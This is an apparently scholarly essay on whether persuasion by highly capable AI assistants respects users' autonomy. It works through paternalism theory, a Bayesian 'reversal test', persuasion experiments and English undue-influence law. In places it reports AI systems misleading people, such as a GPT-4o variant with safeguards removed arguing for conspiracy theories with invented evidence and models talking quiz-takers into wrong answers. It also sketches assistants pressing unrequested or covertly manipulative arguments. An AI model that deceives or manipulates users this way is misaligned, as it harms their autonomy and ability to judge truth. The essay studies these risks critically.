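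Regret is more informative, since it suggests that the person doesn't endorse what she did. But the absence of expressed regret proves little, because people may not return to the chat to complain, or may never realise that anything went wrong. Approval doesn't prove much either, since users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. To find out whether people decide for themselves when to defer, researchers would need to follow them over time, ask why they trust the assistant, and see whether they stop deferring when its advice gets worse.

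### When the AI starts the change

Someone who defers has usually asked a question. Dana decides to find out about the restaurant's prospects, chooses to ask the assistant, and accepts its answer because she had already judged it reliable. Persuasion can begin without any of these steps. Suppose she asks only for help with a budget spreadsheet, and the assistant starts explaining why she should keep her savings in the bank. The assistant has now chosen which of her beliefs to change, and she may never have decided to trust it on that subject. The argument that deferring can be a way of governing herself relied on that decision.

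Persuasion can also leave Dana with a belief that is harder to revise. When she defers, she knows her belief rests on the assistant's word, so if she later learns that its forecasts have been poor, she knows what to reconsider. If the assistant has argued her into the same belief, the conclusion will feel like her own, even if she couldn't have spotted a flaw in the argument, and she may not think to reconsider it.

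She could gain some control over persuasion by inviting it. For example, she might tell the assistant to argue with her whenever it thinks she is about to make an expensive mistake. She would then have chosen who advises her and on what subject, though not when it argues or what it argues for. Without such an invitation, a change of mind is her own only if she was able to judge the arguments.

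## Is it disrespectful to argue someone into what is good for her?

Dana might be able to judge every argument the assistant gives her and still resent the attempt to change her mind. On a traditional view, she would have no complaint. John Stuart Mill, who strongly opposed forcing people to do what is good for them, thought "reasoning" with them and "persuading" them were permissible, as Cholbi (2016) notes. But Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic.

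### Peter, Claire and law school

Tsai's main example is a father, Peter, whose daughter Claire has offers from several law schools and several philosophy PhD programmes. She has a month to decide. Peter doubts that she can consider everything she should, and he thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about both professions. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to hearing that he is wrong.

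Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Washington, sets out three conditions that Tsai considers jointly sufficient for paternalism:

1. Peter acts out of distrust in Claire's ability to gather and weigh evidence for herself in a way that serves her own good.
2. He conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. He intrudes on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently enough to make the decision her own.

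Tsai thinks people need a chance, at least at first, to work out for themselves what sort of life they want, though he doesn't expect them to decide everything alone. Without that chance, he says, "our decisions can feel, indeed be, less fully our own".

Dana's assistant could meet all three conditions. Suppose she mentions on Monday that her friend has asked for money and wants an answer by the end of the month. The assistant predicts that she will overlook the lease and overrate her friend. Within a minute it sends her the closure figures for the town, a list of problems with the lease and a corrected cash-flow forecast. The timing and amount of material suggest that it expects her to get this wrong, and she hasn't yet had time to work out what she thinks.

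If she had instead spent three weeks on the question and then asked what she had missed, she would have welcomed the same facts about the lease.

### What grows with the gap

Intrusion grows most directly, because a faster and better-informed persuader can fill more of the time Dana would have spent thinking. Speaking first also matters more when she can't weigh what she hears. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* gives the example of someone choosing between two diets, each supported by scientific arguments she can't compare, whose choice may depend on which side she hears first. An assistant on Dana's phone can nearly always speak to her before her accountant does.

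The gap in knowledge and arguing skill can make the assistant's distrust more or less obvious. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues investigate whether listeners grow suspicious when a speaker gives more reasons than the conversation seems to need, because they infer that the speaker expected them to disagree. A long list of reasons might show Dana that the assistant doubts her judgment. But a persuader that understood her very well could hide its doubt, perhaps by turning each reason into a friendly question. It would then no longer meet Tsai's condition about conveying distrust, though it would doubt her just as much and she would know less about why it was talking to her that way. Since Tsai offers his conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, the assistant could still be paternalistic, and hiding its doubt may also be manipulative.

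The wider the gap, the better the assistant's grounds for thinking that Dana is probably mistaken about this restaurant. Her own accuracy doesn't change as the assistant improves, but when they disagree, she is more likely to be the one who is wrong. This doesn't show that she would fail to see the mistake if someone pointed it out, which is closer to what Peter believes about Claire.

### Can a well-founded doubt be an insult?

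Some philosophers deny that a low opinion of someone's judgment is an insult in itself. Fox (2019) criticises accounts that define paternalism by such an opinion and treat acting on it as a uniquely serious insult. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that a state doesn't diminish a citizen's moral status when it acts on a justified negative judgment about her reasoning or willpower. Galley holds that distrust becomes objectionable when it exceeds what a person's limitations warrant, and that everyone is short of time, attention and information.

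An example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, which Galley retells, suggests that stepping in for someone can be disrespectful even when you are right. A man at a talk is asking a question when a colleague interrupts, says "Isn't this a better way to put the point?" and eloquently asks it for him. Her version may well be better, but he still has reason to mind, because it was his question.

The most plausible view is that doubting someone's judgment with good reason doesn't insult her, but acting on that doubt can. Dana would agree that she can't assess a commercial lease, so she can hardly take offence when the assistant thinks so too. That doubt justifies telling her about the lease, but it gives the assistant no authority over how much she should risk for a friend, and no amount of knowledge about restaurants would. If Dana had lent money to four friends and regretted it every time,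 the assistant would have good reason to doubt her judgment about friendship as well. She would then be in the position of the man at the talk, and how much to risk would still be her decision, even if she decided badly.

### When silence is the insult

Galley argues that keeping quiet can be paternalistic too, if it comes from distrust. In his example, David, a professor on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner. His waitress, Rebecca, is pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David would like to show her the evidence from his lecture, but he decides that she is incapable of weighing it and says nothing. Galley thinks David wrongs her by treating her as a lost cause, when he should assume that she has made an error that evidence could correct.

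Galley confines this argument to moral and political matters, but it applies fairly well to Dana. If the assistant had decided she was hopeless with money and just helped her format the spreadsheet, she could reasonably feel slighted when she found out. Silence for other reasons need not be a slight. Galley says that if the diner were full, David could leave Rebecca alone out of consideration for her work. An assistant that waited a few days to give Dana time to think would show similar consideration.

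Galley argues against Tsai that each of the three conditions is a matter of degree. Peter would have done little wrong if he had thought Claire might have missed a particular article, offered it tentatively and listened to her case for philosophy. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Peter's refusal to be persuaded in return is a good reason to agree. Bondy adds that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is a form of epistemic paternalism.

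These replies defend rational persuasion when it is done well, but Tsai's complaint still applies to a persuader who does it badly. A wide gap in knowledge and skill at arguing makes it easier to do badly.

### The authoritative air

Galley also responds to Terry Price, who warns that persuasion may lead people to defer to the persuader when they should decide for themselves. Galley imagines a mother, Agnes, who wants her daughter Olivia to believe that it is always wrong to consume animal products. In one version, Agnes gives Olivia a lot of scientific evidence. She doubts that Olivia will see why it supports such a strict rule, but doesn't much care as long as Olivia comes to share her belief. Galley says this isn't rational persuasion, because a rational persuader expects the listener to appreciate the reasons.

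In the other version, Agnes does want Olivia to understand but refuses to hear any objections. Galley thinks this doesn't undermine Olivia's autonomy, since Agnes is asking her to use her own reason. He instead faults Agnes for her "authoritative air", because she treats Olivia as someone who can understand reasons but has none of her own worth hearing.

Galley's defence of persuasion depends on what the persuader can expect of the listener, and a wide gap between them can make that expectation unreasonable. The assistant can expect Dana to see why rent that exceeds the winter takings is bad news, but not why its comparison with several hundred other restaurants is fair. If it presents the comparison as an argument anyway, it is doing what Agnes does with her pile of evidence. It would be more respectful to tell Dana that she will have to take its word for this part, so that she knows she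 is deferring.

Galley adds that if a persuader expects a listener to follow the reasons but she defers instead, the deference is inadvertent and the persuader isn't to blame. That excuse is weaker for AI developers. Experiments have shown that people are about as easily persuaded by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones, so developers can foresee that many users won't check what they're told.

An AI can also seem to listen patiently while speaking with an air of authority. It may answer every objection immediately, with no chance of changing its mind. That authority may be appropriate on leases, because Galley accepts that scientists can speak with authority in their own field. He is more suspicious of it when the subject is "identity-constituting", such as morality, family or a career. If Dana says she would rather lose the money than turn her friend down, and the assistant replies with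 more closure figures, it hasn't taken her reason seriously.

### Beliefs that matter to the person who holds them

Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that political persuasion can be disrespectful even when the persuader listens. "Prima facie" means that there is a presumption against such persuasion, which other considerations can defeat. The argument concerns beliefs that someone maintains largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to her community, and that she or her circle also see as a sign of her good judgment.

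Marshall thinks many political beliefs are like this, while admitting that some of the supporting psychology is uncertain. Dana's faith in her friend could be another example. Doubting him would feel disloyal, and she prides herself on being a good judge of people. According to Marshall, a persuader can then go wrong in three ways:

- **Insensitivity.** The assistant could ignore what the belief means to her and talk only about the lease.
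- **Incivility.** It could tell her, "You believe in this restaurant because you can't bear to let him down." That might be true, but it attacks her view of herself as someone who follows the evidence.
- **Manipulation.** It could work around the problem without telling her, perhaps by praising her loyalty so that she lowers her guard.

Marshall's example of manipulation is a technique for reducing prejudice. Canvassers listen without judging, exchange personal stories, and steer voters towards stating the desired conclusion themselves. Conversations of about ten minutes have shifted opinions by several percentage points, and the shifts have lasted for months. But the canvassers seem more open-minded than they are, and they don't disclose what they were taught about how persuasive stories are. Marshall says the good the technique does may justify using it, though the canvassers may still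 owe the voter an apology.

The better the assistant understands Dana, the less excuse it has for insensitivity and the more easily it can manipulate her. Incivility is more forgivable between friends, who can point out each other's illusions because they have helped each other before. Dana and the assistant lack that history, since she has never had to talk it out of wishful thinking about a friend.

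Marshall suggests a more modest goal. The assistant could try to convince Dana that one clause in the lease deserves another look, rather than that the restaurant will fail. It could also ask open questions without pushing for a particular answer, as therapists do in motivational interviewing. That would be respectful only if the questions were sincere, and if the assistant had already decided against the plan, it would be pretending to explore it with her.

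### Finding out who you will become

*Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (Akhlaghi 2022) defends a right that applies only to choices about transformative experiences. An experience is transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and also changes your core preferences and values. Examples in *Transformative Experience* (Crockett 2026) include becoming a parent, moving to a new country and going to war.

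In one of Akhlaghi's cases, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid job in the city to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen considers trying to stop him. She might say that he would be worse off, but neither of them can know beforehand what teaching will be like for him, or what he will care about once it has changed him. If his interests change, it is also unclear whether she should protect his present interests or his future ones.

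Akhlaghi concludes that Siavash has a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for himself whether to discover who he will become. Other people may interfere only if something outweighs that right, for example when someone wants to find out what it is like to go on a killing spree.

Interference includes rational persuasion. Shireen could respect Siavash's ability to reason and still violate this right by arguing too early or too forcefully, or by speaking as if she had special knowledge of what teaching would be like for him. This seems too strict as a general rule, because a friend who warns Siavash about the evenings he will spend marking hardly needs to justify doing so. The right is more convincing as a protection against pressure than against information.

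Dana's investment probably isn't a transformative choice. Her daily life would stay much the same, and she can imagine fairly well what it would be like to have £60,000 less. If she were planning to leave her job and run the dining room with her friend, her case would be much more like Siavash's. On Akhlaghi's view, the right is stronger when a choice is more likely to affect someone's identity, so it protects the decision to go to university far more than the decision to try a cheeseburger for the first time.

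A very capable AI might have the special knowledge that Shireen lacks. Akhlaghi doubts that anyone can know how such an experience will feel to someone else, because people's histories differ so much. One man might feel love when he holds his newborn, while his brother feels dread when he holds his own. But an assistant that knew Dana well, and knew how thousands of similar people had fared after leaving their jobs for restaurants, might predict her feelings better than she could. It would then not be claiming knowledge it lacked. Dana would still have the right, because Akhlaghi bases it on the value of shaping one's own life. The assistant could respect that right by telling her it had a prediction and letting her choose whether to hear it.

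### Can software be disrespectful?

This may seem irrelevant if an AI has no attitudes. Peter insults Claire partly because of what he thinks of her, but the assistant may have no opinion of Dana.

One answer is to look at how the assistant treats Dana. Suppose it would show her accountant the lease and let him draw his own conclusion, but gives her only a verdict. Then it is treating her as less capable than him, whatever is going on inside it. Marshall cites an account on which an insult expresses a lack of due regard, even if nobody intends any offence. On that account, the assistant's words might insult Dana even if it has no contempt for her.

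Another possibility is that the disrespectful attitude belongs to the people who made the assistant. *Paternalism at a Distance* suggests that a government's paternalistic policies may similarly give citizens reason to worry that policy-makers hold them in contempt. A company would show such contempt if it trained its assistant to push hard because it thought its users were fools. But the paper also argues that state paternalism is less likely to stigmatise anyone than paternalism between individuals, because laws are general. An assistant loses much of that advantage because, even if its makers set a general policy, it applies the policy to Dana by assessing her in particular.

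Even if both answers fail, the assistant can still intrude on Dana's thinking by overwhelming her with reasons before she has formed a view, whether or not anyone distrusts her. Intrusion is therefore the part of Tsai's argument that most surely applies to AI.

### Timing, invitation and tone

If Dana has until the end of the month, the assistant can tell her on Monday that there is a problem with the lease and offer to go through it once she has read it. If she is about to transfer the money tonight, it should tell her about the problem at once. It should also go slowly enough for her to think. Slowing down would probably make it less persuasive, as it did for the AI in the experiments on UK policy.

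It matters a great deal whether the person invited the argument. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai's paper, agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but holds that the central wrong is going against the person's will. On this view, Dana can make an argument welcome by asking for it. If she says she has heard enough, the assistant should stop, however good its next argument is. Marshall adds that people may agree to a conversation without realising what they could lose by it. If Dana asks about the cash flow and the honest answer would reveal that her friend has hidden his debts, the assistant could first warn her that the answer concerns more than money.

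Tsai thinks hedges and prefaces can help by acknowledging that the decision belongs to the listener. Marshall warns that phrases like "this is just my opinion" are often hollow. They can also be misleading, because an assistant that is 95% sure the restaurant will close shouldn't sound as if it were guessing. It can be direct about the forecast and tentative about what it doesn't know: "I think this restaurant will very probably close within three years. I can't tell you what you would lose by saying no to him."

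## If the AI could have argued you into the opposite view, what is being convinced worth?

Suppose the assistant waits until Dana asks, keeps a friendly tone and convinces her that the restaurant will fail. She may treat her change of mind as evidence that it will, because she started out hopeful. How good that evidence is depends on whether the assistant could just as easily have convinced her that the restaurant would succeed.

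### The reversal test

The reversal test is whether the persuader could have convinced the same person of the opposite by the same permitted means. If the assistant, saying only true things, could also have made Dana certain that the restaurant would thrive, her belief depends on which side the assistant took.

The worry is much older than AI. *The sophist in the server* compares language models to the sophists of ancient Greece, who could defend or attack a thesis with equal skill. Armstrong (2017) gave an early version of the test for AI in *Hacking humans*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. When another user asked whether an AI was really so different from a very charismatic person, Armstrong replied that people often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. They accept twenty minutes of quiet discussion, have doubts about raving to a crowd, and call it brainwashing to keep someone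 awake for twenty days while repeating the same thing. An AI might change people as much as the dubious methods do while using only methods they consider safe.

The other user pressed him on when such changes would be bad, since a university also changes its students' beliefs. Armstrong gave a formal answer about AIs that keep to some condition, such as saying only true things or only arguing calmly. If such an AI can still convince any human of any belief, the condition does too little to limit its power, and the process is "unlikely to be truth-tracking". He added that an AI that can't convince everyone of everything may still have too much power.

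### What being convinced is worth in numbers

No existing system can convince anyone of anything, so it helps to have a version of the test that comes in degrees. Bayes' rule provides one:

odds after being convinced = odds before × P(convinced if true) ÷ P(convinced if false)

Being convinced of a claim is evidence for it only to the extent that you are more likely to be convinced if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Dana initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 1. An ordinary adviser would convince her with probability 0.90 if the claim were true and 0.30 if it were false. Being convinced is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, so her odds become 3 to 1 once the adviser convinces her. A much stronger persuader might convince her with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.90 if it were false.

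| | Convinced if true | Convinced if false | Ratio | Chance the claim is true once she is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adviser | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| Much stronger persuader | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |

The stronger persuader is better at convincing Dana of true claims, but she learns almost nothing about whether a claim is true from being convinced by it. She would learn more in the rare cases where she remained unconvinced, because the chance that the claim was true would then drop to 33%.

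A persuader that almost always succeeds with both true and false claims must have a ratio close to one, because probabilities can't go above 1. These figures also assume that the persuader is as likely to argue for a claim when it is false as when it is true, which an honest persuader would not be.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring this ratio. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most quiz takers could chat with a partner, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the partner would argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing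 for. Quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful.

| | Chose the partner's answer when it was right | Chose the partner's answer when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |

So if a quiz taker had no idea which answer was right and ended up agreeing with Claude, there was about a 66% chance that the answer was right, compared with 71% for a human persuader. Claude persuaded people more often, especially when it argued for wrong answers, so agreeing with it was slightly weaker evidence that the answer was right.

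Some people would have agreed with Claude without being persuaded, though, because those who took the quiz alone already got 70% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. We can roughly correct for the baseline by assuming that nobody moved away from the answer Claude was defending. Out of every 100 answers in each case, Claude then corrected 12 of the 30 that would have been wrong (40%) and spoiled 15 of the 70 that would have been right (21%). The ratio of the two rates is again about 1.9.

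That ratio is well above one, but these people would still have done slightly better by keeping their own answers. Claude changed 15 answers from right to wrong for every 12 it corrected. When someone disagreed with Claude, the odds that Claude was right started at 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by 1.9 gives about 57 to 70, or a 45% chance.

A second experiment used another model, DeepSeek v3, and partly different questions. People chose its answer 92% of the time when it was right and 35% when it was wrong, a ratio of 2.6. On the questions the two experiments shared, DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than humans only when it argued for the wrong answer.

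Liu and colleagues link part of Claude's advantage to how often it used words like "absolutely" and "definitely". A persuader can use those words to argue for either answer. Their evidence for the link comes from word counts, so another feature of Claude's writing could be responsible.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The experiments by Costello and colleagues come closer to Dana's situation, because people discussed a claim they had brought themselves. Earlier dialogues of this kind had durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers had models argue both for and against people's conspiracy theories to test whether they could increase belief as easily.

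Since most of the theories were false, a model arguing against one was usually on the side of the truth. Dividing the average effect of arguing against a theory by the average effect of arguing for it gives a rough stand-in for the ratio:

| Model | Belief raised when arguing for | Belief lowered when arguing against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 0.9 |
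| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 2.4 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the ratio was about one. But the ratio compares average shifts in belief, which can hide how many people changed their minds. In the experiment with safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when the model argued for it. If only a shift that large counts as being convinced, the ratio is 2.3.

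One participant went through something close to a reversal test in a single session. The participant was 49% confident at first that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99% confident after GPT-4o had argued for the theory, partly with invented evidence. The researchers then revealed that the AI had misled the participant and arranged a second conversation, in which the model corrected the false claims. Confidence fell to 10%. The means of persuasion weren't quite the same in both conversations, because the second had the advantage of the researchers' admission.

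The condition closest to Dana's honest assistant required the model to use accurate claims, and there the ratio rose to 2.4. Part of that improvement came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. In the rest, belief rose by nearly 8 points, so the ratio was only about 1.4. When the model did argue for a theory, the listener's reaction was a weak guide to whether the theory was true.

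When newer models were allowed to invent evidence, the ratio ranged from about 0.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was better at promoting the theories than at arguing against them, to 1.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

### When persuasive arguments stop being evidence

Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that a ratio close to one would damage far more than individual conversations. He expects AI to become much more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, without becoming reliably truthful. This could happen even if developers mean well, because truthfulness is harder to train than persuasiveness. People can tell when a model has persuaded them, but they often can't tell whether its conclusions are true.

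Such models would produce many arguments that are persuasive but "infelicitous", which means that the conclusion is false or the argument gives no good reason to believe it. Being persuaded by an argument would then no longer be a good sign that it is sound. Learning this would give you what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If you learn that a thermometer reading 20 degrees is broken, for example, you lose your reason to think that the room is at 20 degrees, though it may well be. Deller concludes that people who form beliefs through AI-generated arguments won't have knowledge, even when the beliefs are true.

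His argument rests on how common bad arguments become, not on the mere possibility of error, which would be an old sceptical worry about everything. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat, but the test became unreliable in the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a lookalike that also passes it.

McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, accepts Deller's conclusion but thinks the jewellers' problem was the quantity of moissanite. In the same way, AI could ruin persuasiveness as a sign of truth by producing huge numbers of arguments, even if each is no more convincing than a good human one. Suppose 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones are in circulation, and people find 90 of the sound ones and 30 of the unsound ones convincing. A convincing argument then has a 75% chance of being sound. If the number of unsound arguments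 rises to 900 and people still find 30% of them convincing, 270 unsound arguments will be convincing, and the chance drops to 25%.

McKenna also asks whether Deller's argument would count against intellectuals too. Intellectuals skillfully defend incompatible conclusions, so many of their persuasive arguments must be bad, yet few people think it is impossible to learn from them. According to McKenna, Deller's best answer is that people produce such arguments slowly and with difficulty. The real difference between intellectuals and AI would then be how many of these arguments they can produce.

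For Dana, it matters where an argument comes from. If her friend sends her a polished business case that he asked an AI to write, both versions of the problem apply. He could have asked for an equally polished case for a nightclub, and she doesn't know how many drafts he threw away. Her own assistant is a single source, and she may know something about its record. McKenna's point about quantity has less force there, so the assistant's persuasiveness matters more.

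### Checking the argument step by step

Even a very strong persuader is unlikely to convince Dana of something false when she can check every step of the argument, so the ratio stays high. If the assistant says that rent of £4,000 a month comes to £48,000 a year, she can do the multiplication herself, and eloquence wouldn't get her to accept £84,000.

However, a persuader needs only one bad step, and it can put that step where Dana is least likely to notice it. Suppose she accepts sound arguments 95% of the time and typical flawed ones only 5% of the time. The ratio is 19, so if she starts at 50%, an argument that convinces her should leave her 95% sure of its conclusion. If the persuader uses a kind of flaw that she misses 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.6 and she should be only 61% sure. An honest assistant wouldn't look for such a flaw, but it might make a mistake of that kind without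 noticing.

Checking the steps also won't show Dana what the assistant left out. The reply works for proofs and sums, and for the parts of her decision that resemble them.

### Discounting clever arguments

Experts often remain unconvinced by arguments they can't immediately answer. A physicist who receives plans for a perpetual motion machine will assume they contain a mistake, even if she can't find it. She starts with odds of perhaps one in a million that the machine works, and no plausible likelihood ratio would raise those odds enough for her to take it seriously.

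She can do this because she already knows a lot of physics. Dana has no comparable knowledge of restaurants, and at 50% almost anything can move her. If she discounted every clever argument, she would ignore the good ones too. Deller makes a similar point about epistemic vigilance, people's evolved capacity to guard against misinformation. He thinks people will either stay open to AI-generated arguments, which leaves the original problem in place, or become so wary that they reject sound arguments along with unsound ones.

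The quiz suggests some middle ground. As it went on, people became less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but their acceptance of its right answers did not decline significantly. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, people chose Claude's answers 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, a similar experience made no significant difference.

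So people can learn to discount a persuader selectively, at least if they know enough to tell when it is wrong. These quiz takers got most of the answers right without help and had ten questions to judge the persuader by, but Dana has only one restaurant and will have to wait years for the result.

### Trusting an honest persuader

The most natural reply to the reversal test is that an honest assistant wouldn't use its power to mislead. It might have been able to convince Dana that the restaurant would thrive, but it would never have tried unless it believed that. Deller's argument assumes an AI that isn't reliably truthful, so it doesn't directly apply to one that is.

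The reply is correct as far as it goes, and the odds form shows what it relies on. If Dana becomes convinced only when the assistant argues for a claim and its arguments work, the ratio is the product of two others:

- how much more likely the assistant is to argue for a claim when it is true;
- how much more likely its arguments are to convince her when the claim is true.

Suppose the assistant argues for 95% of true claims and only 5% of false ones, and Dana again starts at 50%.

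| | Assistant's choice of claims | Success of its arguments | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only states its verdict | 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 | none given | 95.0% |
| It argues, and false claims often fail to convince her | 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 | 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3 | 98.3% |
| It argues, and nearly always convinces her | 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 | 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06 | 95.3% |

When false claims often fail to convince Dana, her own judgment catches some of the assistant's mistakes, and the arguments raise her confidence from 95% to over 98%. When the assistant can nearly always convince her, even of false claims, an evening of argument raises her confidence only 0.3 points above what a one-line verdict would have given her. Nearly all her evidence then comes from the assistant's choice of which claims to defend. She is in effect relying on its honesty and competence, even if she feels she is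 relying on the facts about the lease.

*Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* calls it "persuasion via trust" when someone believes a claim because another person has said it. Dana's belief doesn't fit that definition, since the assistant gave her arguments and she followed them, but it is worth almost exactly as much as a belief based on trust. The arguments may still be useful in other ways, such as helping her explain her decision to her friend.

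An honest but incompetent assistant wouldn't help her much either. If it sincerely argued for 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and nearly always convinced her, she should be only about 61% sure of what it told her. The evening might feel the same to her as one with the more reliable assistant.

Dana also can't rely on the conversation to tell whether her assistant is misleading her. In the experiment with safeguards removed, Costello and colleagues found that people's trust in AI rose more after the model had promoted a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one. People thought its arguments were stronger when it promoted the theory, and about equally unbiased in both cases. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in either direction. To judge how far to believe her assistant, Dana would do better to check how its past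 forecasts turned out than to ask it for another argument.

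## Would the objection also rule out teachers, lawyers and useful AI advice?

Dana's solicitor could probably argue her into either view of the lease, since his job includes arguing for whichever side he represents and she knows little law. Few people would say she stops running her own life when she listens to him. If his advantage over her in knowledge and argument is acceptable, it is hard to see why an AI's wouldn't be.

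### The case that the objection proves too much

None of the four steps in the argument against the common view is specific to AI. According to step 2, someone can't assess the reasons she hears if the gap between her and the speaker is large enough. Most people who listen to a surgeon or a physics teacher are in that position. A patient who agrees to a heart operation after hearing the surgeon's reasons would seldom have noticed if those reasons had been bad. A schoolgirl who comes to believe in electrons can't check the experiments. The gap is even wider when parents talk small children into brushing their teeth and staying off the road.

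If the argument is sound, all these listeners lose some control over their beliefs and choices. Most people would rather conclude that the argument is wrong. Someone who refused to be persuaded of anything she couldn't check would also have less control over her life, because she couldn't sensibly rent a shop or choose between two treatments. She even learned to assess reasons partly from adults who could have persuaded her of almost anything when she was six.

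AI systems out-persuade skilled people in experiments, but that doesn't settle whether the objection is right. A parent's advantage over a six-year-old is surely larger than a chatbot's over a debater, and we don't object to parents persuading their children.

A better answer is that nobody relies on a solicitor's honesty and good intentions alone. Other safeguards also protect Dana, whether or not she thinks about them.

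### What makes a wide gap tolerable

Her solicitor has a duty of loyalty, so he has to put her interests ahead of his own and generally can't act for both her and her friend if their interests conflict. She can also sue him for negligence, and his regulator can stop him practising, so he has a reason to be careful even when he doesn't feel like it.

Dana can take the lease to another solicitor who understands it just as well, and the landlord's solicitor will also be looking for errors. Her own solicitor has limited influence over her, because he advises her on one matter for a few hours and doesn't discuss her friendships. If he is too cautious, that harms his own clients but not those of bolder solicitors.

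Pupils and children are also protected because they may one day catch up. A physics student can later check what her teacher told her and find the mistakes. Dana will probably never catch up with her solicitor, so she depends more on the other protections.

| Protection | Dana's solicitor | Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Must put her interests first | Aims at her good, but its maker has no settled duty to put her first |
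| Liability | She can sue him, and he can lose his licence | She would have to sue a company, probably under terms it wrote |
| Rivals | Any competent solicitor can check his work | People may be unable to check it, and other AI systems may share its errors |
| Reach | One matter, for a few hours | Any subject, at any hour, with millions of other users |
| Catching up | Unlikely | Unlikely, and the assistant keeps improving |

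Reputation gives Dana some protection in both cases, because people listen less to a source whose loyalty they doubt. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. But reputation protects Dana only against a bias that somebody has noticed.

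### How English law treats persuasion by someone you trust

English courts have long had to decide when trust makes persuasion suspect. The law of undue influence lets a court undo a gift or contract if someone obtained consent to it by unacceptable means. The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which dealt with eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, began by accepting that people try to influence one another's decisions all the time.

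Normally, someone who alleges undue influence has to prove it. But she can shift the burden of producing evidence to the other side by showing two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other party, or he had gained some ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it.

The other party then has to show that she acted freely. If he can't, the court infers that he abused his influence. Lord Nicholls gives the example of a nineteenth-century father who got his children to mortgage their inheritance to pay his debts. The children knew little about business and weren't fully independent of him. He didn't come to court to explain himself, and the children won.

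The law is especially strict with solicitors, doctors and parents. Courts assume that they had influence over their clients, patients and children, and won't hear evidence to the contrary. So the law treats a wide gap as a constant risk in the relationships that were supposed to show it is harmless.

The second condition keeps this from condemning ordinary advice. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence whenever a child gives a parent a birthday present or a client agrees to pay a solicitor's fees. The condition goes back to *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given its superior almost all her property. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The court held that the presumption applied, but she lost because she sued too long after leaving. Lord Justice Lindley said that a small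 gift would need no justification, but the recipient must justify one too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to explain.

### Good intentions are not a defence

Another judge in *Allcard* said that a court could intervene without finding that the recipient had done anything wrong. The court intervenes as a matter of public policy, to prevent abuse of the influence such relationships create. The Court of Appeal adopted that statement in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), which concerned Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who relied on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, for shopping and meals.

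Pritler had several times raised the idea of giving Osborn his savings before she agreed. She and her son then cashed in his investments, and he gave her £297,005, almost 92% of the assets he could readily spend. The trial judge accepted that he meant to make the gift. But Osborn had never told him the total or discussed the tax, which was nearly £50,000. The Court of Appeal decided that he hadn't made the gift "only after full, free and informed thought about it", and set it aside.

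Osborn later lied about Pritler's finances to his family's solicitors, so she is a poor model of an honest adviser. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports a better example, in which the recipient of a gift lost her appeal despite stressing that nobody had alleged any wrongdoing by her.

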